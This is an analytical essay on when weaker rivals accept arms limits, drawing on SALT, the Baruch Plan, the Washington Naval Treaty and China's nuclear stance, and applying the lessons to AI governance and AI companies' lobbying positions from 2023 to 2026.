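The Department of Defense dates the Soviet build-up to the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union concentrated on ICBMs and went from about 200 in 1964 to about 1,100 by late 1969.

American launcher numbers levelled off in 1967, but American forces continued to improve. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a plan for the 1968 budget, recommended keeping 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By 1972, 400 of them would be a new version that could carry three warheads, each able to hit a different target. The memorandum also recommended 31 submarines with Poseidon, a new missile that could carry about ten warheads. The United States could therefore accept a limit on launchers and still multiply the number of targets it could hit.

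Johnson repeated the freeze offer to Khrushchev's successors. American officials told reporters in December 1966 that they had proposed a freeze that year but received no favourable response, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Wants A Halt To Arms Race*. By then they had also begun to worry about the missiles the Soviet Union was deploying to shoot down incoming warheads.

Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on 21 January 1967 to propose talks on curbing the strategic arms race. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Kosygin replied on 27 February that his government was prepared to continue the exchange of views. The Soviet Union then had well under half as many strategic launchers and bombers as the United States, so it was willing to talk long before parity, although talking did not commit it to anything.

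The two leaders met at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that missile defences would make both sides build more offensive missiles to overcome them, so both should limit defences. Kosygin was furious. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he thought it irresponsible and immoral to give up defensive weapons in favour of offensive ones.

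Kosygin may have been sincere, but McNamara's proposal also favoured the United States, which had more offensive missiles. If neither country had defences, the larger American force would be certain to get through, while a Soviet defence might have offset some of that advantage. The Soviet Union had already started building one around Moscow, and the United States had deployed nothing comparable.

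Soviet leaders delayed formal talks for another year by linking them to the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East, according to the U.S. State Department. The two sides agreed in July 1968 to hold the talks. The Soviet army invaded Czechoslovakia the next month, on the eve of a further announcement, and Johnson left office before any talks took place.

### Talks open as the gap closes

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. By then the Soviet Union had about as many ICBMs as the United States, but its total strategic force was still only about two thirds the size of the American one. The biggest change was that the Soviet Union was adding a couple of hundred missiles a year while the United States was adding none.

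This reversed what each side wanted. Garrity and Mahan show in *Nixon and Arms Control* that President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted above all to stop the growth of the Soviet missile force. The Soviets preferred to limit only missile defences, which would have let them finish modernising their offensive missiles. The American missile defence programme, Safeguard, had up to 12 planned sites and was, at least on paper, more capable than the Moscow system. Nixon treated it as his main bargaining chip, even though Congress might have refused to pay for it.

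In December 1970 Moscow formally proposed a treaty on missile defences, with offensive limits to follow. Kissinger replied in January 1971 through a secret channel to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, offering to accept a treaty on defences if the Soviets started no new ICBMs while the two sides negotiated an agreement on offensive weapons. The Soviet leadership accepted the idea in principle in February, and the two governments announced the understanding on 20 May.

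The leader had once offered a freeze to preserve its advantage, and now sought one to stop its rival from overtaking it. Each time, the side that was growing faster was less interested in an immediate freeze.

### Unequal launchers in 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two defence sites, with 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement limited offensive missile launchers for five years and allowed the Soviet Union more than the United States.

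| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Total after trading in old launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Heavy bombers, not limited | about 450 | about 140 |

(The Defense Department's history gives 744 American submarine launchers, but the agreement's protocol says 710. The totals are smaller than the sums of the two limits because each side had to retire older launchers to reach its submarine maximum.)

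The simplest reason for the difference is that the agreement froze launchers at the number that existed or were under construction, and the Soviet Union had more of both. The United States had no programme to build more within the five years, so it gave up little by agreeing not to.

The higher Soviet limit also compensated for American advantages elsewhere. The United States had more accurate missiles, a head start in putting several warheads on one missile and, by common estimates, more than twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1972. The Interim Agreement restricted none of these. The United States also had bases close to Soviet territory and about three times as many heavy bombers.

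A country with 100 missiles carrying three warheads each can strike twice as many targets as a country with 150 single-warhead missiles, even though the second country has 50% more launchers. The United States held a similar advantage over the Soviet Union in 1972, but it was temporary. The Soviet Union could learn to put several warheads on its own missiles, and would then have the same technology as well as more launchers.

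American officials were particularly worried about *throw weight*, the load a missile can carry towards its targets. Soviet missiles could generally carry much more than American ones, so they had room for more or larger warheads. The Department of Defense feared that accurate Soviet missiles with multiple warheads could eventually destroy most Minuteman missiles in a surprise attack.

US officials disagreed about how urgent this threat was. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs thought such an attack would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, and the Air Force considered the danger to Minuteman greatly exaggerated. Analysts at the National Security Council added that American submarines could retaliate even if Minuteman was vulnerable. But the fear shaped the next round of talks, because the United States, which had been ahead, now thought it might be behind.

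### Forward bases and allied submarines

Whether the 1972 limits were fair depended on which weapons counted as strategic. The United States defined strategic weapons mainly by range. The Soviets wanted to count any nuclear weapon that could hit the other superpower's territory. Under the Soviet definition, an American bomber in West Germany was strategic because it could reach the Soviet Union, while a Soviet missile of the same range was not, because it could hit West Germany but not the United States.

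The disputed American weapons, known as *forward-based systems*, included nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles stationed in and around Europe and Asia. The Soviets also raised the American submarine bases in Scotland and Spain. The Soviet Union had no comparable bases near the United States, having tried and failed to create one in Cuba.

The Soviet argument was as much about where American weapons were based as about how many there were. A bomb dropped on Leningrad would do the same damage whether the aircraft came from Britain or North Dakota. The United States replied that its forces at forward bases existed to defend allies, whom the Soviet Union threatened with hundreds of shorter-range missiles. Kissinger thought the issue was critical to relations with NATO and to the freedom to move American forces around the world. As one option, his panel of officials considered insisting that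 any agreement on forward bases also cover Soviet weapons that could hit American forces and bases abroad.

The two sides also disagreed over whether to count allied forces. In May 1972 the Soviet delegation formally stated that the United States and its NATO allies together had up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers. Of these launchers, 656 were American and the other 144 were British and French. The Soviet delegation claimed the right to add more if the allies did, and the American delegation rejected the claim.

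Which side was ahead could depend on what was counted. With bombers included, the 1972 limits allowed the Soviet Union about 2,500 launchers and bombers and the United States about 2,160, a Soviet lead of about 340. Adding the 144 British and French launchers reduces that lead to about 200. Adding 500 forward-based aircraft as well puts the Western side ahead by about 300. The figure of 500 is only an illustration, since the number depended on which aircraft could reach Soviet territory and return. Counting Soviet missiles aimed at Europe would put the Soviet Union ahead again.

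The Soviets agreed to leave forward-based systems out of the Interim Agreement, which was easier to accept because they had more launchers than the Americans. The Americans then found it harder to demand equal numbers without reopening the dispute over those systems.

### Equal security and essential equivalence

*Equal security* was the Soviet principle that an agreement should leave both sides equally safe after accounting for geography, allies and forward bases. It could therefore justify unequal numbers. The wording came from a principle that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly adopted for disarmament talks in 1961, which Tsarapkin quoted in his 1964 speech. Under that principle, no state was to gain a military advantage at any stage, and security was to be "ensured equally for all". The two sides had not agreed on how to measure equal security.

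The American side introduced the term *essential equivalence* in the 1970s to mean overall equality between strategic forces that differed in composition. The idea grew out of the Senate's objections to the Soviet launcher advantage. Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured strong defences, led the critics. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, it adopted Jackson's amendment, which asked the president not to accept any future treaty that limited American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. Because the amendment covered only intercontinental forces, it left out forward-based systems, which the Soviets most wanted to count.

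Jackson had influence because a permanent treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Nixon even let him choose the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks.

James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, gave essential equivalence a more demanding meaning. According to the Department of Defense, he didn't think equal numbers of launchers or warheads would be enough. He wanted rough equality in throw weight, which would have required the Soviet Union to restrain its heavy missiles. Kissinger and his staff paid more attention to what the Soviets might accept, and preferred to bargain over numbers of launchers and multiple-warhead missiles.

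At a breakfast in August 1974, Kissinger asked whether the United States could let the Soviets have more launchers in return for an American advantage in multiple-warhead missiles. Schlesinger rejected the idea, arguing that more warheads wouldn't help if American missiles lacked the accuracy and throw weight to destroy Soviet silos.

Each side asked for equality where it felt behind and was reluctant to equalise its own advantages. The Soviets pointed to American bases and allies, and the Americans to Soviet launchers and throw weight. *Counterforce Deadlock* (Carde 1984), a student paper at the US Army War College, argues that the United States only ever accepted parity in numbers of delivery systems, because it always expected superior technology to keep it ahead. That does not describe every American official, but it fits Nixon and Kissinger's decision to reject a ban on multiple warheads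 while the United States led in them.

### Equal totals at Vladivostok and in SALT II

A second round of talks opened in Geneva in November 1972. The Americans wanted equal totals for ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers together, with each side free to choose its own mix. Kissinger's panel considered three levels:

- 2,500, the current Soviet level, would be easiest to negotiate, but Kissinger doubted that Congress would pay to build up to it.
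- 2,200, the current American level, would require Soviet cuts that he didn't expect Moscow to make.
- About 1,500 looked good for the strategic balance, but needed more study before the Americans could propose it.

President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok in November 1974 and agreed to limit each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. The Soviet Union dropped its demand that American forward-based systems be counted or compensated for, and the totals excluded British and French forces. In turn, the United States gave up its demand for cuts in the heaviest Soviet missiles. The Soviets could keep about 300 of these, a type the Americans did not have.

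The ceiling set equal numbers for both sides, as Jackson's amendment had called for, but it did not provide the equal throw weight Schlesinger wanted or equal security as the Soviets defined it. It was also high enough that the two sides could reach equality with very little disarmament. From the late-1972 totals, the Soviet Union would have had to remove about 100 launchers and bombers, and the United States could have added 200.

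Turning this outline into a treaty took almost five more years, partly because the sides disagreed about American cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber. President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The treaty kept the equal limit of 2,400 launchers and bombers at first and lowered it to 2,250 by the end of 1981. To meet the lower limit, the Soviet Union, which had declared the larger force at the signing, had to remove 254 launchers and bombers, while the United States had to remove 33.

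The preamble to the SALT II treaty endorsed "the principle of equality and equal security", although the treaty's main limits followed the American way of counting. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never held one. Both countries still largely kept to the limits for several years.

The Department of Defense also reports a central criticism of both agreements, that they moved the competition into areas they didn't restrict well. The 1972 limits didn't restrict multiple warheads or modernisation. More warheads per missile increased the advantage of striking first, since one attacking missile could destroy several in their silos. The balance could therefore become more dangerous even with numerical parity.

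### Whether parity was the deciding condition

Soviet conduct on offensive missiles fits well with the claim that the Soviet Union accepted limits only near parity. It refused every American freeze proposal while it was far behind, began negotiating seriously as its ICBM force drew level, and signed in 1972, when it had more launchers than the United States. But the two sides were equal only by some measures, and the Soviet Union signed even though it had fewer than half as many warheads as the United States.

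The Interim Agreement didn't limit warheads, however. Perhaps a laggard will accept limits on what it already has enough of, as long as it can keep catching up elsewhere. That would explain why the Soviets signed the agreement, and why the 1964 proposal to freeze the kinds of weapons as well as their numbers appealed so little to them.

The United States fits the claim less well. In 1972 it accepted a launcher limit only 73% as high as the Soviet Union's. It could because it had compensating advantages and no plans to build more launchers. So a laggard on one measure may accept a freeze well short of parity if it was not going to catch up on that measure. The Senate then made sure that the government would not accept such a limit again.

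### Cost and missile defences

Cost must have mattered, since the Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and carried a comparable military burden. Soviet negotiators proposed cutting military budgets by 10% to 15% in 1964, the same year they rejected the freeze. But resources were already strained then, and the Soviet Union still went on to pay for an enormous missile programme. Cost can therefore explain why the Soviets wanted to stop at some point better than it can explain why they stopped in 1972. Parity may also have made the cost harder to justify, because each extra missile is worth less to a country that can already destroy its rival.

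The fear of an American lead in missile defence fits the timing better. Kosygin rejected limits on defences in June 1967. That September the United States announced a defence system of its own, and in June 1968 the Senate voted to fund it. Three days later, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko announced that Moscow was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. By 1970 the Soviets themselves were asking for a treaty on defences alone. Carde suggests that they had also lost confidence in their own system after poor tests, and had cut the planned deployment by a third in 1967.

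The missile-defence treaty is therefore the strongest evidence against a strict parity rule. The Soviet Union had a working system around Moscow and the United States had none, but the Americans looked likely to pull ahead. The Soviets, who lagged in technology, accepted an equal limit to stop a gap from opening, much as Halpern had expected. The limit was also very low, so the Americans gave up the potential to build 12 sites while the Soviets kept the one they cared about most.

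This explanation fits the offensive agreement less well. Moscow tried to get the limit on defences without an offensive freeze, and accepted the freeze because Washington insisted. Nixon and Kissinger believed that Safeguard gave them the leverage to insist. If they were right, parity may have made the freeze acceptable to the Soviets, while the threat of an American defence gave them a reason to agree to it.

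### Recognition and détente

Soviet leaders also wanted the United States to treat their country as an equal. Halpern quotes Khrushchev's 1961 demand that "with equal strength, there must be equal rights". Carde calls the recognition of parity in the first SALT agreements a tremendous psychological milestone for a country that had been a peasant autocracy about 50 years earlier. This desire for recognition can explain why the Soviets found a percentage cut with a public declaration of inferiority so unattractive, and why they cared about phrases such as "equal security".

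The desire for recognition as a military equal is difficult to separate from parity itself. A country can hardly win that recognition with a quarter of its rival's forces, so both explanations predict an agreement at about the same time. Their predictions would differ if a leader offered a much weaker rival equal status and equal limits. The closest example is the nuclear umbrella, which the Soviets proposed and the Americans refused.

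*Détente*, the easing of relations between the superpowers, gave Moscow other reasons to sign. Nixon thought Soviet civilian leaders wanted better relations because of economic difficulties and the threat from China, but that the military opposed arms control. Kissinger was prepared to hold up talks on Berlin that mattered to Moscow, and wanted to use America's new contacts with Beijing to put pressure on the Soviets. That pressure was probably real, because China and the Soviet Union had fought on their border in 1969.

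But relations were also improving in 1963 and early 1964, when the two countries had just signed a nuclear test ban and installed a hotline, and the Soviets still rejected the freeze. Good relations alone were evidently not enough to win their agreement, although they stood to gain much more from the thaw of the early 1970s than from the one in 1963.

Much of this account of Soviet motives comes from Americans. Nixon and Kissinger guessed about a leadership they knew mainly through Dobrynin, and Halpern inferred private aims from public actions. Tsarapkin's speech is a Soviet source, but he gave it to win over an international audience. Pietrzyk (1986) complained in an undergraduate thesis, *The Decline of Arms Control*, of a notable lack of information about how Soviet leaders made policy. Memoirs and some archives have appeared since then, but no Soviet record is yet as complete as Nixon's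 tapes or the minutes of American officials arguing over what to offer. Without a fuller record, nobody can say how much weight the Politburo gave to status, money or China.

### Inspection

A change in verification may also explain part of the Soviet change of mind between 1964 and 1972. The earlier freeze required inspectors on Soviet territory, which the Soviets called espionage. The 1972 agreements relied instead on each side's satellites and other means of watching from outside. The planned NATO nuclear force, which the Soviets had also objected to in 1964, had been abandoned by then.

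After Khrushchev fell, the arms control agency had considered a simpler offer, in which both countries would stop building new sites for ICBMs and missile defences for two years, with no inspectors. The administration did not approve the proposal, so the Soviet Union never had to say whether it would accept a freeze without inspections while it was behind.

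## Other arms agreements between unequal rivals

Too much changed between 1964 and 1972 to tell from the Soviet case which change made the strategic arms agreements possible. Three other cases involve different combinations of conditions. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. In 1922 Japan agreed to keep three battleships for every five American ones. China has about a sixth as many usable nuclear warheads as the United States and has so far refused any limit on them.

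### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would control atomic energy everywhere, and only it could research atomic explosives. The plan would take effect in stages, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place. Baruch had also added penalties that no country could veto in the Security Council, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant.

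The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts. He wanted a treaty that banned atomic weapons first. The ban would have applied equally to both countries, but only the United States, the leader, had bombs to give up. It would have had to destroy them within three months of ratification, while the Soviet Union would have kept its veto over enforcement.

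The two positions looked fairly close at first. A newspaper report from July 1946, *SOVIET'S PROPOSAL*, had the American delegation seeing no difference in principle between them. What divided them was whether a ban could come before a working system of control. The order mattered because either side might walk away halfway through:

| If the deal collapses after the first step | United States | Soviet Union |
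|---|---|---|
| Controls first (American plan) | Still has its bombs, and has learned where Soviet mines and plants are | Has no bomb, and has lost time and secrecy |
| Ban first (Soviet plan) | Has no bombs, but knows how to make them | Has no bomb, but may have kept working on one in secret |

Each side proposed the order of steps that would leave it better off if the agreement collapsed. Even under the Soviet plan, the United States would have kept some of its lead, because it could rebuild a bomb faster than the Soviet Union could develop its first. The American plan would have widened the lead in knowledge, since a ban on national research most hinders the country that hasn't finished its research. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay that applies the case to AI, describes the American side of the bargain as a "pinky promise" to disarm eventually.

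The United States refused to disarm first partly because it was bringing its soldiers home quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe, so it needed the bomb to make up for its weakness in conventional forces. According to a history of the talks by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the overall proposal.

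The commission approved the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Talks dragged on until after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949.

Better terms might not have persuaded the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Soviet documents in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. A country working hard on its own bomb may turn down every offer that would stop it. The plan's failure is therefore good evidence that a laggard will reject terms that would keep it from catching up, but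 weak evidence about which guarantees would have changed its mind.

### Battleships and Pacific bases

The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 is the best counterexample to the idea that laggards insist on parity. The United States proposed that the main naval powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and scrap enough to reach a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan welcomed the pause but rejected the ratio. It also wanted to keep its new battleship *Mutsu*, and eventually did.

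Japanese naval planners wanted 70% of American strength rather than 60%. With 70 ships to America's 100, Japan would have an advantage of 7 to 5 if it met only half of the American fleet at a time. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, the planners calculated that this advantage in a first battle would leave them strong enough to win the next one.

A standard formula for gun battles shows why the ten points mattered. If fighting strength grows with the square of the number of ships, the winner's survivors are the square root of the difference between the squares. With 70 ships against 50, Japan would win with about 49 left, and face the other 50 Americans on nearly even terms. With 60 ships it would win with only 33 left and probably lose the second battle. (Real battles are much messier, and the United States might not have divided its fleet.)

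Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60% over the protests of his own officers. In return he obtained Article XIX of the treaty, which froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the American bases in the Philippines and Guam but not those in Hawaii. The First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes the article as compensation for the inferior ratio.

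Article XIX made it less dangerous for Japan to have fewer ships. Without a strong base in the western Pacific, an American fleet would have to fight thousands of miles from its repair yards, while Japan's fleet would be close to home. Some American naval officers worried that they could no longer defend the Philippines. The Soviet Union later made a similar argument about geography, but in 1922 the leader accepted Japan's and wrote it into the treaty.

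Kato also had to consider that, without a treaty, the United States had enough industry to outbuild Japan almost indefinitely, so refusing 60% might have left Japan with much less. He also wanted better relations with Washington and healthier public finances. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that Kato saw an advantage in making the Americans shrink their fleet. A ratio usually helps the leader preserve its lead, but this one also stopped the lead from growing.

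The Washington Naval Treaty left some types of ship unrestricted, and the navies soon raced to build cruisers. The powers held further conferences in 1927 and 1930 to extend the limits to those ships. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and at the next conference, in London, it demanded the same upper limit as Britain and the United States. Both refused, and Japan walked out in January 1936. The Washington limits expired at the end of that year.

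Japan was still the weaker industrial power in 1934, so Kato's argument for a ratio still applied. The biggest change was in who made the decisions. Kato had died in 1923, and the officers who had opposed the ratio from the start, and who thought a war with the United States was inevitable, had gained influence. Japan had also invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations. Its demand for equality may therefore have come as much from its plans for expansion as from resentment at the ratio. Compensation had persuaded one government to sign, but a later government didn't feel bound by the deal.

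### China's refusal to join nuclear limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep respecting its central limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement, but President Donald Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that would include China.

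China refused that month. Yeni Şafak's *China rejects US demand to join trilateral nuclear disarmament talks* (2026) reports that its Foreign Ministry said Chinese nuclear forces were "not in the same league" as the other two countries'. Whether that is true depends on what one counts. The table uses estimates for January 2026 from Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). The last two rows add up their figures for individual weapons and leave out China's medium-range missiles and bombers.

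| | United States | Russia | China | China as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | 34 | 2% |
| All usable warheads | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | 17% |
| Usable and retired warheads | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 | 12% |
| ICBM launchers | 400 | 324 | 475 | 119% |
| ICBM and submarine launchers, long-range bombers | 745 | 592 | 547 | 73% |

China is further behind the United States in warheads than the Soviet Union was in launchers in 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union counted launchers in the 1970s, and by that measure China is closer to the United States than the Soviet Union was when their talks began. But 320 of China's launchers are silos for one type of missile, and Kristensen and Korda assign only 150 warheads to that type. If only 150 of those silos counted, China's share in the last row would drop from 73% to 51%.

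Warheads are also hard to count from outside, and China has never published a total. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) can reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. It also notes that in 1984 American intelligence projected that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. But in 2020, the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s.

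The Pentagon now expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030; 1,000 would be 27% of the present American stockpile. An earlier Pentagon projection of 1,500 by 2035 would still be less than half of that stockpile, and Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the expansion will lead to parity. But SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. China's argument that its arsenal is too small for it to join arms control therefore gets weaker every year.

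China's official position is that the countries with the largest arsenals have a special responsibility to make "drastic and substantive reductions", according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The paper says that China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires and would never use nuclear weapons first. It also argues that openness about intentions matters more at present than openness about numbers, a position that suits China because it prefers not to reveal its numbers. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that the Chinese paper offers little explanation for the build-up.

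Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports that Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, thinks the main motive for China's buildup was a belief that its apparent weakness was encouraging the United States to be more assertive. If so, a freeze at 17% would preserve the apparent weakness that Beijing was trying to end.

In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They made no commitment to limit their arsenals and gave no timetable, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But there were two hints of progress. Xi's statement didn't repeat China's usual condition that the other two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. And the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)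 reports that Trump told Fox News the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States got rid of 2,000 weapons.

This is only Trump's account of a private exchange, and he did not specify which weapons would count. If all 2,000 were usable warheads, the United States would keep 1,700 and China would have 36% as many. If retired warheads counted, the United States could make two thirds of the cut with weapons it already plans to dismantle, and the ratio of China's arsenal to the American one would rise only to 20%. Either way, China would have asked for much less than parity.

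An equal ceiling would favor China far more. At 1,500 usable warheads each, the United States would have to remove 2,200 and Russia 2,900, while China could add 880. Any cut the United States makes to satisfy China also leaves it weaker against Russia unless Russia cuts too.

### What separates the signers from the refusers

| Laggard | Strength compared with the leader | What the leader proposed | What the laggard wanted | Result |
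|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1946 | No bombs | Controls, then disarmament | Disarmament, then controls | No agreement |
| Japan, 1922 | 60% in capital ships, under the treaty | Fixed ratio | 70%, then limits on bases | Signed, left after 14 years |
| China, 2026 | 17% in usable warheads | Three-way limits | Deep American and Russian cuts | Dialogue only |

The simplest explanation is that a laggard will sign only when it is fairly close, and that 60% was close enough. But Japan also expected to fall further behind without an agreement, whereas the Soviet Union in 1946 and China in 2026 were both gaining. Whether a laggard expects to gain or lose ground could also explain why the Soviet Union refused a freeze in 1964 but accepted limits on missile defences in 1972, when it feared an American lead. It explains Japan's withdrawal less well, because the treaty still protected Japan from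 being outbuilt.

Inspection would explain the pattern about as well as whether the laggard was gaining. Laggards refused the Baruch Plan and the 1964 freeze, which both involved intrusive inspection. They signed the Washington treaty, which had no inspectors, and the 1972 agreements, which relied on satellites. China is both gaining and secretive, so its case doesn't help to choose between the two explanations.

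Several rules will usually fit so few cases, and it is easy to find another after seeing the results. These cases are also famous, and were chosen here because they differ in the size of the lead. Vaynman's much longer list of arms control agreements would be a better test of a rule, although it omits the offers that laggards refused. The United States was a leader in every case, so any pattern may partly reflect how Americans negotiate.

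These cases are more useful for ruling out general claims than for establishing them. Japan's signature refutes the claim that a laggard never accepts less than parity. Its withdrawal shows that compensation doesn't guarantee a lasting agreement, but one withdrawal can't show how long such agreements usually last.

### From battleships to AI

The Washington treaty limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. AI capability has no comparable unit to count, and indexes disagree about how far behind a laggard is. Negotiators could count chips instead, but 60% of the leader's chips might produce much more or less than 60% of its capability. A laggard can get more out of the same chips by copying better training methods, whereas Japan could not copy a finished battleship. An agreement that limited only chips could move the competition into algorithms, much as the treaty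 moved naval competition into cruisers.

Kato's bargain also worked because a smaller fleet could still defend Japan. China can similarly deter an attack with far fewer warheads than the United States has. Nobody knows whether a country could also be secure with weaker AI than its rival's. A guaranteed 60% of the leader's capability may be worth little if the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage. It may be quite acceptable if AI is more like an ordinary industrial technology, and a leader could then compensate the laggard by limiting its own military uses of AI, much as the United States agreed not to fortify Guam.

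AI may be easier to limit than battleships were in one respect, because a laggard has reason to fear its own AI, whereas Japan had no reason to fear its own battleships. The strength of that fear may depend on what has already gone wrong. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that the world had seen atomic bombs destroy cities before anyone tried to control them, and that future technologies may not give such a clear warning.

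AI negotiators would also have much less time. The Washington conference took only about three months, but the signatories didn't exchange ratifications until August 1923, a year and a half after signing. The average American lead over China in AI is less than half that long.

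## AI companies' positions on binding limits, 2023 to 2026

AI companies lobby over laws, publish safety policies and sometimes delay their own models, though they can't sign treaties. Their ranks in the race change within months, so the same executives have argued about limits both while leading and while trailing. This makes it possible to check whether their views changed with their rank.

### The pause letter and OpenAI's licensing proposal

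In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model and the best available. The proposed limit was the same for every lab, but because it was set at GPT-4's level, other companies could have caught up with OpenAI during the pause.

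Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, signed the letter. He had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada about two weeks earlier, and he announced it as a rival lab in July. A halt at OpenAI would have helped his new company, which had no model. But Musk had been calling AI a danger to humanity since 2014, when he had no lab of his own to promote, so his signature is about equally consistent with self-interest and sincere worry. Amodei didn't sign, although Anthropic was also behind OpenAI.

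Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the letter calling for a pause lacked technical detail about where one was needed. In May 2023 he asked a US Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Google, which was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, told the US Commerce Department in June that it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators.

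Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. The charge is somewhat plausible, because licensing burdens small companies more than large ones. But Altman wanted to exempt smaller models, and Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had pressed European officials not to treat general-purpose models like its own as high-risk. A company that mainly wanted to shut out competitors might have welcomed that classification. OpenAI seems to have wanted strict rules for future models and light ones for the models it was already selling.

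### Open models and the European rules

In late 2023, European negotiators were deciding whether the EU's AI Act should put special duties on the largest models. Mistral, a French company founded that spring and far behind OpenAI, argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. The final Act included duties for the largest models, with a threshold based on the computing power used in training.

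In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral agreed to sign it. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Mistral's chief executive also joined other European executives that month in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act.

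Mistral and Meta both trailed the leaders, but they also had a reason unrelated to rank to resist binding limits. Both published their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. After publishing the weights, a company can't monitor users or withdraw the model, as it could if it only sold access to the model on its own servers. This makes it much harder for the company to follow a rule that holds developers responsible for misuse.

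### The split over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 and the governor vetoed it in September. The rankings below are rough because the top models were very close that summer.

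| Company | Standing in August 2024 | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At or near the top | Opposed, preferring federal rules |
| Google | At or near the top | Opposed |
| Anthropic | At or near the top | Benefits probably outweigh costs, after amendments |
| Meta | Slightly behind, with open weights | Opposed |
| xAI | Newcomer, catching up fast | Musk said it should probably pass |

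A company's position in the race doesn't explain this split. OpenAI and Anthropic were about level but took different sides, and Meta and xAI, which were both trying to catch up, also differed from each other.

In 2023 Altman asked for AI licences, a form of government approval, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous". By then OpenAI's lead had shrunk and Washington had become much more hostile to regulation. Either change could explain his shift.

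### Promises that depend on who is ahead

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise is unusually generous for a possible laggard, and it is close to enterthewoods's argument for pausing when behind.

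OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies for its pledge to stop competing, and no outsider can enforce it. The pledge has had no visible effect. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI or passed it, and OpenAI was still competing with it.

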